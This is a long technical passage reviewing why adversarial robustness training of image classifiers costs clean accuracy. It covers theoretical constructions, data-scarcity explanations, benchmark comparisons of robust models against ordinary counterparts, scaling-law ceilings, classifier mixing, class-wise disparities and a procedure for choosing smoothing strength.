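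Rewording is a more realistic test for a content-moderation classifier, which scores messages for harmful content, because people express the same request in many ways. Certificates that cover edits of one or two characters are too narrow to cover a paraphrase. A direct test is to collect several wordings of each message, have people confirm that they mean the same thing, and compare the scores. If two wordings score 0.9 and 0.2, the classifier has a fault much like a spike, even though the texts may be many edits apart. As with images, a decision can also flip where the surface is nearly flat, so the test should report both the change in score and how often the decision flips.

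## Must smoothing cost accuracy?

On photographs, most smoothing methods lower clean accuracy once the training set is large, and researchers still disagree about why. *Robust Alignment* (2026), an attempt to raise clean and robust accuracy together, describes the trade-off as inherent in adversarial training but also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on this. The drop may be inherent in the task, in which case no training method can avoid it, or it may come from having too few training examples or from the training objective of a particular method.

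### One strong feature and many faint ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some tasks a classifier can become robust only by losing accuracy. They construct a two-class problem in which the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, which vary independently around ηy with a standard deviation of 1.

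Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. The argument then has five steps:

1. The strong feature alone gives the right class 95% of the time.
2. A single faint feature gives the right class only 50.8% of the time.
3. The average of all 10,000 faint features is centred on 0.02y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 97.7% of the time.
4. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 moves the centre of that average to −0.02y. It now has the right sign only 2.3% of the time.
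5. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the faint features, even though they improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. The best classifier for those inputs combines both kinds of feature and is right 99.2% of the time, so robustness lowers accuracy on them by about four percentage points.

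The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker can shift each feature by 2η or more, robust accuracy is at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

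Attacked inputs look exactly like ordinary inputs from the other class. After the attack, a typical input with label 1 has a strong feature of 1 and faint features centred on −0.02. An unaltered input with label −1 looks the same when its strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label most inputs that look like this −1, so it gets most of the attacked ones wrong. More training data can't help, because even a classifier that knows the exact probabilities faces the same limit.

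Some experiments show a similar pattern. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, including more of the weakly predictive features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) added extra dimensions to CIFAR-10 images without changing the training procedure. This raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 90.5% to 95.6%, but the loss became extremely steep along the added dimensions.

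### What the theorem assumes

The theorem implies a substantial trade-off only when the strong feature is wrong fairly often. A classifier that relies on that feature alone loses at most 1 − p in clean accuracy, which is only 0.1 percentage points at p = 0.999. At that value of p, the formula's limit for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is far above 100%, so it places no constraint on the classifier.

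The attacker must also be able to reverse genuine evidence about the class. In the example, a typical input with label 1 has a true probability above 0.999 of belonging to class 1. Among unaltered inputs that look like its attacked version, only about 0.6% belong to class 1. The best classifier for unaltered inputs follows this drop, so its response surface is steep but has no spike. Making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy in this example because it flattens a slope needed to classify unaltered inputs accurately.

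Photographs seem different, because a person still sees a cat after the attack and so must be using features, such as shape, that are both robust and highly predictive. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may rely on these features for their accuracy and would lose some of it without them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still gives conflicting data distributions and non-robust features as the main explanations of the trade-off.

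### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in standard image datasets. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table lists the smallest distances they found.

| Images | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual attack limit |
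|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. In every row, the distance between classes is at least three times the attack limit.

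Yang and colleagues then prove that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right, even after any change to the input smaller than r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An input from class A starts at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from every other class. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from A and more than r from the others. The classifier's scores are the distances divided by r, so their slope is at most 1/r. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for whole classes, r would be 0.106, or 27 gray levels, compared with the usual attack limit of 8.

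The classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' construction. The faint features have no upper or lower limit, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the theorem doesn't describe real images.

The measured distances are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they compare samples, not whole classes. Inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' own construction would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate and robust. Among 50,000 inputs from the example with 10,000 faint features, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, about 100 times the attack size of 0.04, because with so many features, random variation alone makes at least one differ by that much. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between samples and classes, but expect close pairs to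 be too rare to matter on the test sets.

Even if the classes are far apart, a learning algorithm still has to locate them. Suppose all the images in a collection are at least 0.2 apart, and someone labels them by tossing a coin. The same construction gives a smooth function that fits every label and withstands any change smaller than 0.1, but the function does no better than guessing on new images.

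Real training has a similar problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and about 93% under a 10-step attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network fit its training images robustly, but much of this robustness didn't carry over to new images.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods, and one of their experiments supports this. Adding dropout to TRADES on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least some of the original loss was avoidable. But robust classifiers may also be harder to find in principle. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a robust classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is merely accurate.

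### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust training can lower accuracy even when a perfect robust model exists and every label is correct. They attribute this to the training data leaving too much about the model undetermined.

They illustrate this with a linear model that has three features and uses the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the true weights on the first two features are 1 and 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which gives no information about those two weights, so the model sets both to 0. Adding a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, changes both weights to 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right, is off by 0.5.

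The extra example's effect on error for new data depends on how much each feature varies. If both features have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second feature instead has a variance of 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75 because the extra example, though correct, shifts error onto the feature that varies more.

Robust training adds many examples close to the original ones, which can have the same effect. In another illustration, the true curve is a staircase. With few training points, ordinary training fits a straight line that stays close to every step. Robust training has to reproduce the flat steps around the training points, and the resulting curve is far from the true one elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the gap between the two methods shrinks here as training points are added.

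Unlabelled data can also supply the missing information. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra inputs, which are then used in the robust training of a second model. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the second model's error on unaltered inputs is no higher than the first model's, and that permitted changes to the input don't increase the second model's error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data.

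On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. The same images raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two methods shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

It isn't clear whether enough data would close the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap shrank on CIFAR-10 as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when data were plentiful. Both results can be right, because the gap can first widen and then close as data increase if the attack is weak, according to a proof by Min and colleagues that Raghunathan and colleagues cite. If the attack is strong enough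 to change the true label, the gap never closes.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data. But extra data may not make a network smoother if the network also fits the wrong labels. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) proves for several simplified two-layer networks that fitting noisy labels forces the average slope to grow with the size of the training set. This result is a counterpart to the universal law's limit on the steepest slope.

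### An objective that asks for constancy

Adversarial training gives every permitted version of an image the original label. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that this smooths the model too much wherever the true probability changes.

Suppose the true probability of class A is 0.9 at x and 0.6 at a nearby point x′. A model that outputs exactly these values is perfect, but the usual robust loss still penalises it, because the loss compares the model's output at x′ with the truth at x. The KL divergence between them is 0.23.

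Pang and colleagues' alternative, SCORE, compares the classifier's output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, so a classifier that outputs the true probabilities always has a loss of zero. Nobody knows the true probabilities at x′ for a photograph, so they minimise SCORE indirectly. If the loss is a distance metric between probabilities, the usual robust loss and SCORE differ by at most a constant C, which is the largest change in the true probabilities within the permitted region, averaged over inputs.

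Reducing the usual loss lowers this limit on SCORE, but once the loss is below C, the model is smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional test where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual loss reached about that value, while the usual loss kept falling. On image datasets, Pang and colleagues found that replacing the KL divergence with squared error improved existing methods.

This explanation applies only if the true probabilities change within the permitted region. If every permitted version of a cat photograph is certainly a cat, C is zero and the two objectives have the same solution. SCORE also removes part of the conflict by redefining robustness. In the example with strong and faint features, a classifier that outputs the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero, but shifting the faint features by 0.04 cuts its accuracy to about 10%.

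### Changes that alter the label

Some permitted changes alter what people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that turn one digit into another without changing a robust model's prediction. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program found the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label.

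The program succeeded on 21% of the digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. With changes of up to 0.4, it succeeded on 37%, and researchers altering digits by hand succeeded on 88%. One model had a certified robust accuracy of 87% at 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 60% of the digits altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. Its certificate correctly guaranteed that changes of up to 0.4 would not alter its prediction, but that prediction was wrong when the changes turned the image into a different digit.

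These results also weaken the argument from class separation. The closest MNIST training digits with different labels were 0.737 apart, which suggests changes of up to 0.37 are safe. But some changes of at most 0.3 made people see a different digit. The altered digits weren't in MNIST, so the distances between MNIST digits overstate the distance between the categories people recognise.

A better measure of distance would avoid the problem, but finding one is as hard as classifying the images. Every image of a cat would have to be closer to every other image of a cat than to an image of anything else. Anyone with such a measure could classify images perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

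*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label after an attack of size 8/255, so people would reach a robust accuracy of only about 90%. The human study was small, and it used attacks on a highly robust network, which tend to produce images that also fool people. The limit applies to robust accuracy, and it lowers clean accuracy only to the extent that ordinary images resemble the altered ones.

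### Slope limits and blurred predictions

A limit on the slope of the logits doesn't restrict where the class boundary can go. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show this for two classes by setting the logit to the distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope never exceeds 1, however jagged the boundary is. They also trained one network with a slope limit of 1 to reproduce a nearly fractal snowflake, and another to fit 99.96% of randomly assigned labels on CIFAR-100.

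The choice of limit can still affect accuracy, as it did in Chiron and colleagues' networks. With a low limit, moving the boundary away from a large group of examples lowers the loss, even if the network then misclassifies a small group.

Béthune and colleagues trained a network on two classes, each with 90% of its examples in a large cluster and 10% in a small one. Multiplying the logits by a small constant inside the loss made the network ignore the small clusters, while a large constant made it fit them. With a well-chosen constant, a small network with a slope limit of 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Much of the loss of accuracy usually blamed on slope limits therefore comes from the settings of the loss function.

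A low limit does restrict the probabilities. Suppose two images from different classes are an l2 distance of 0.5 apart, and the true label of each is certain. With a limit of L = 1, the difference between the two classes' logits can change by at most √2 × 0.5, or 0.71, from one image to the other. If the boundary is halfway between them, each image has a margin of at most 0.35, so the model gives the correct class a probability of at most 59%. It classifies both images correctly, but its confidence is far too low. With L = 16, the probability could be as high as 99.7%.

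This happened in practice too. The network that Chiron and colleagues trained with L = 1 was under-confident by 23 points on average, while the one with L = 128 was over-confident. Temperature scaling can correct the average confidence, but it rescales all logits equally, so it can't steepen the surface only at a genuine jump, such as a legal age limit.

### Do real categories have smooth boundaries?

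Some sceptics think many real categories have no smooth boundary. Whether a business plan leads to a profit, for example, may depend on tiny details. They compare this to Newton's method, a step-by-step procedure for solving equations, where a slight change in the starting point can lead to a different solution. The starting points that lead to each solution form regions with fractal boundaries. If categories are like this, a classifier can't be both accurate and robust near the boundary.

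The opposing view is that a classifier can learn a boundary that isn't smooth, and that networks make mistakes even when the boundary is smooth. In the concentric-spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues, the true boundary was as smooth as possible, but training still produced distorted ones. Even if the true boundary were jagged, we would have no reason to expect the network's irregularities to be in the right places.

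How much accuracy smoothing loses depends less on how jagged the boundary is than on how many real inputs lie close to a change in the true label. A smooth boundary through a crowded region can affect more inputs than a fractal one through an almost empty region. But the problem shrinks more slowly as ε decreases if the boundary is fractal. If inputs are spread evenly over a plane, making ε ten times smaller reduces the share of inputs within ε of a smooth boundary by a factor of 10, but by a factor of only about 5.5 for a snowflake like the one in Béthune and colleagues' test.

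Whether smoothing reduces accuracy also depends on the kind of label. People label photographs by looking at them, so an invisible change can't alter the label they would give. Profits and medical outcomes don't depend on what anyone sees, so small differences in the inputs can matter much more. But a classifier usually has only rough and incomplete measurements of the causes. Businesses with identical records may succeed or fail because of details the records omit. The true probability for a given record is an average over those details, and this average can change gradually even if the outcome is extremely sensitive to its causes.

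### Which costs are unavoidable

A loss of accuracy is inherent if it would remain with unlimited data and perfect training. This happens when permitted changes to the input alter the true label, or when high accuracy depends on faint evidence that an attacker can reverse. Both losses disappear if the permitted change is small enough and the classes don't touch. A low slope limit also unavoidably makes the predicted probabilities less accurate where the true probabilities jump, but it need not change the predicted class.

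When smoothing lowers accuracy because there is too little data, the problem is statistical. It can occur even when a perfect robust classifier exists, and more examples, labelled or unlabelled, can reduce it. The method is at fault when the loss-function settings are poorly chosen, the training generalises badly, or the objective requires constant predictions where the correct answer changes.

For CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, data and methods probably account for much of the lost accuracy, because extra unlabelled images raised both clean and robust accuracy. How much of the loss is unavoidable is still unknown. The measured distances between classes don't rule out an unavoidable loss. Concluding from the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues that it is large would require evidence of how well robust features alone can classify photographs. The effect on accuracy also depends on the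 type of change a network is trained to withstand. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand rotations and shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

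## How much accuracy smoothing costs in practice

Papers on robust training usually report a new model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether robust training lowered it by 2 points or 10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers.

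The models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry. It restricts which models can enter because a standard attack gives reliable estimates only for some designs. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, especially where AutoAttack seems to have overestimated robustness.

### 186 robust models and their ordinary counterparts

For each robust model, Bunzel looked up the published clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, using public model collections and the papers that introduced each design. This produced a reference for 184 of the 186 models, 90 with exactly the same architecture and 94 with a related one. For example, no published figure existed for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16, a very large image network, so its reference is the 95.34% that the smaller WideResNet-40-8 reaches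 on CIFAR-10.

The table gives average accuracies, followed by the average number of points by which the robust models' clean accuracy falls short of three references.

| Test | Models | Clean | Robust | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
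| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The matched gap is the better estimate of how much accuracy robust training loses. The best ordinary models often have newer designs, and some were trained on enormous extra datasets, so the last column also reflects those differences. A few robust models beat their matched reference, but none by more than 0.4 points.

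These averages include old and weak methods, so they overstate what a developer would lose today. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the ten models most robust to l-infinity changes average 93.7%.

The most robust of these is a WideResNet-94-16 with an extra post-training step called MeanSparse, which has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 1.7 points below the reference for WideResNet-40-8. MeanSparse models also lead the other three tests, with 95.5% clean and 87.3% robust accuracy for l2 changes on CIFAR-10, 75.1% and 44.8% on CIFAR-100, and 78.8% and 62.1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best robust models are therefore nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images, but they still misclassify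 about a quarter of images under attack.

### Errors in both directions

The CIFAR-100 gap of 17.5 points is probably too large. Bunzel puts the leading model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, less than 6 points above the leading model. There are only ten exact matches, but their average gap of 14.0 points is a safer estimate.

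Other choices make the gaps too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the l-infinity tests used extra training data, which would probably have helped their ordinary counterparts too. Some large robust networks are compared with smaller ordinary ones. For ImageNet, Bunzel took many references from an older training recipe, although a newer one gives better results for the same architectures.

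Some of the paper's captions also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the ten most robust models average nearly 94%. The tables are more reliable because they match the text.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newest model in the comparison is from 2024. The oscillator network described earlier has since scored slightly higher than the MeanSparse model in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy, though its guarantees cover much smaller changes.

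Many new training methods have been tried only on small networks, where the loss of accuracy is larger. *Robust Alignment* lists an established method, AWP, at 54.1% clean and 25.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18. That clean accuracy is almost 19 points below Bunzel's reference of 72.9% for the same architecture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its add-on for existing training methods makes networks more robust but modestly lowers clean accuracy, which the paper calls a common trade-off.

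### A scaling law with a ceiling near 90%

Larger networks and more images have raised clean and robust accuracy together. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this could go on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using TRADES and a limit of 8/255. They then fitted a formula to the loss on test images. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

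loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but the third never shrinks. A straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step attack:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With 316 million parameters and 100 million perfect images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, and the predicted accuracy is about 74%. With unlimited parameters and images, only the constant term of 0.48 remains, which gives a ceiling of 89.8%. Flaws in the images from one of the best generators in the study raise the constant to 0.56 and lower the ceiling to about 84%.

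Progress towards the ceiling is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of images, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. That is roughly 700 million times the compute used to train their best model, a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. By their formula, the best use of that compute would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images.

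The formula is more useful for short extrapolations. According to the formula, the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

The ceiling is much less certain, because it is extrapolated from experiments that used a tiny fraction of the compute. A second formula that also fits the data has a constant of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

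### What people see in the attacked images

To find out why there might be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team classified the attacked images and then the originals. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

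The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

The close match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. There were only three participants, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network instead of them. An attack designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further. High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a network sorts images as people do, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes for robust ImageNet models.

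### How much data robust training needs

Generated images help because learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple two-class task, whatever the training method. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for their task, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

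In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert construct a task with a much larger difference. Each input has 22 strong features, each randomly 1 or −1, and one faint feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations of strong features. The faint feature is a tiny number, positive for one label and negative for the other.

An ordinary classifier can predict every label correctly from the sign of the faint feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule instead. But the rule has no pattern, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of it. The classifier can only guess on the other combinations, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. Although a perfect robust classifier exists, no training method can find it from that much data.

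Prach and Lampert found a similar but less extreme pattern in the photographs of CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered from most to least variation. Removing the first 512 directions left about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% accuracy. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network that used only these reached 43% on test images.

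They then kept only the 16 strongest directions and those ranked after the first 512. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these images. A network with a slope limit of 1 had a certified robust accuracy of 35%, because the strong directions were poor predictors and the useful ones were too faint to withstand an attack.

On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy for l2 changes of 36/255. At that rate, going from 62% to 90% would take about 50 times as many images, and probably more, since the gains shrink at high accuracy. Training for longer on the same images helped much less than adding data.

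Prach and Lampert designed a single network with a slope limit that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another, so the architecture was not the obstacle to either. Similar networks could also fit the training images almost perfectly and robustly, but they could not do this and also generalise to new images.

### Mixing a robust model with an ordinary one

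A developer who already has an accurate model and a robust one can combine them without further training. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

mixed = (1 − α) × ordinary + α × robust,

where α is at least one half. They first replace the ordinary model's probabilities with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. It can then overrule the robust model only if the robust model's top two probabilities differ by less than (1 − α)/α.

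Suppose α = 0.6, so that this threshold is 0.67. On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the ordinary model predicts "cat", while the robust model gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58 and "dog" 0.30, which corrects the robust model's mistake. On an attacked photograph of another cat, the ordinary model predicts "dog", while the robust model gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.05. The mixture gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.43, so the attack fails.

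This works because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS enlarges this difference in confidence by rescaling the robust model's logits, shrinking small ones towards zero and raising the results to a power. After the robust model is attacked on a small set of images, a quick search sets α and the three numbers that control the rescaling.

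The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture.

| Images | Robust model alone | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% |

The largest gain is on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.9 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.9. Some of the gain comes from the ordinary models' extra training data. But when Bai and colleagues mixed two networks that differed only in the strength of TRADES, the mixture still balanced clean and robust accuracy better than single networks trained at intermediate strengths. Enlarging a TRADES network to the size of the mixture did not help.

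Mixing requires running two models on every input, although the extra computation can be as little as 25% when the robust model is much larger than the other. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi prove in *Mixing classifiers to alleviate the accuracy-robustness trade-off* that, under mild assumptions, a mixture has a certified radius if its robust model can be certified.

However, mixing protects the label without smoothing the response surface. The ordinary model's prediction still flips abruptly, and each flip moves the mixed probability by 1 − α. With α = 0.6, a tiny change to an image can lower the probability of "cat" by 0.4 while the label stays the same. If a lender used the mixed probability to set interest rates, those rates would still have spikes.

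### Some classes lose far more than others

An average accuracy loss of a few percentage points can hide a much larger loss for one class. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. The table gives error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes. Under attack, the ordinarily trained network got every image wrong.

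| Class | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, adversarial | Increase | Error under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |

The cat class lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with another architecture, another dataset, l2 perturbations and randomised smoothing.

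They explain this with two classes that follow bell curves, one wider than the other. Suppose the narrow class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the lowest average error is −0.34, which puts 5% of the narrow class and 12% of the wide class on the wrong side. An attacker who can move any input by 1 effectively shifts the centres to −1 and 1, so the best cut-off becomes 0.24. On unaltered inputs, this new cut-off lowers the narrow class's error to 1% and raises the wide class's to 19%. The average error rises by less than 2 points, but all of the lost accuracy is in the wide class, which already had the higher error.

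In the CIFAR-10 experiment even the easy classes became less accurate, so a shift in the boundary can't fully explain the loss. But *GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier findings that robust accuracy differs systematically between classes, sometimes by more than 30 points.

Most remedies give the weaker classes more weight during training or adjust the size of the attack for each class. Xu and colleagues limit how far any class's error may exceed the average. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) trains the class weights together with the network. But according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), increasing the influence of an under-represented group can leave its members closer to the decision boundary and easier to attack.

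### Choosing how much to smooth

No single strength suits every classifier, so a developer has to measure the trade-off on the task at hand:

1. Train an ordinary model with the same architecture, data, augmentation and tuning effort as the smoothed ones. Its clean accuracy is the reference.
2. Train models at several smoothing strengths, from very weak to clearly too strong. The strength may be a penalty's α, the β in TRADES, the noise level σ or the size of the training attack.
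3. Measure clean and robust accuracy on a development set. Keep the test attack the same for every model, even if the training attack varies.
4. Plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy, and drop any model that another one beats on both.
5. Check the accuracy of each class for the models that remain.
6. Choose one and measure it once on the test set.

If the concern is sensor noise or inconsistent loan decisions rather than an attacker, the vertical axis should show how stable predictions are under that noise or under small differences between applicants. The ordinary model may not have the highest clean accuracy, because a slope penalty can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce.

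The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used as the reference. In the TRADES results given earlier for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% at β = 0.1 to 81.7% at β = 5. The loss is 1.7 to 11.3 points relative to the 93.0% that Bunzel uses for an ordinary ResNet-18, but 3.6 to 13.2 points relative to the 94.9% that the ordinary ResNet-18 reached in the CURE experiments. Training the reference model oneself removes this uncertainty.

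To choose a point on the curve, it helps to estimate the share q of inputs that an attacker will alter. Expected accuracy is then

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

Among the five TRADES networks, β = 0.1 is best if q is below about 18%, and β = 5 is best only if q is above 59%. The ordinary network is better than all five if q is below 6%, or below 12% if its clean accuracy is 94.9%. The calculation assumes that every attack is as strong as the test attack and that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, errors on attacked inputs should count ten times as much, which makes stronger smoothing worthwhile at a much smaller q.
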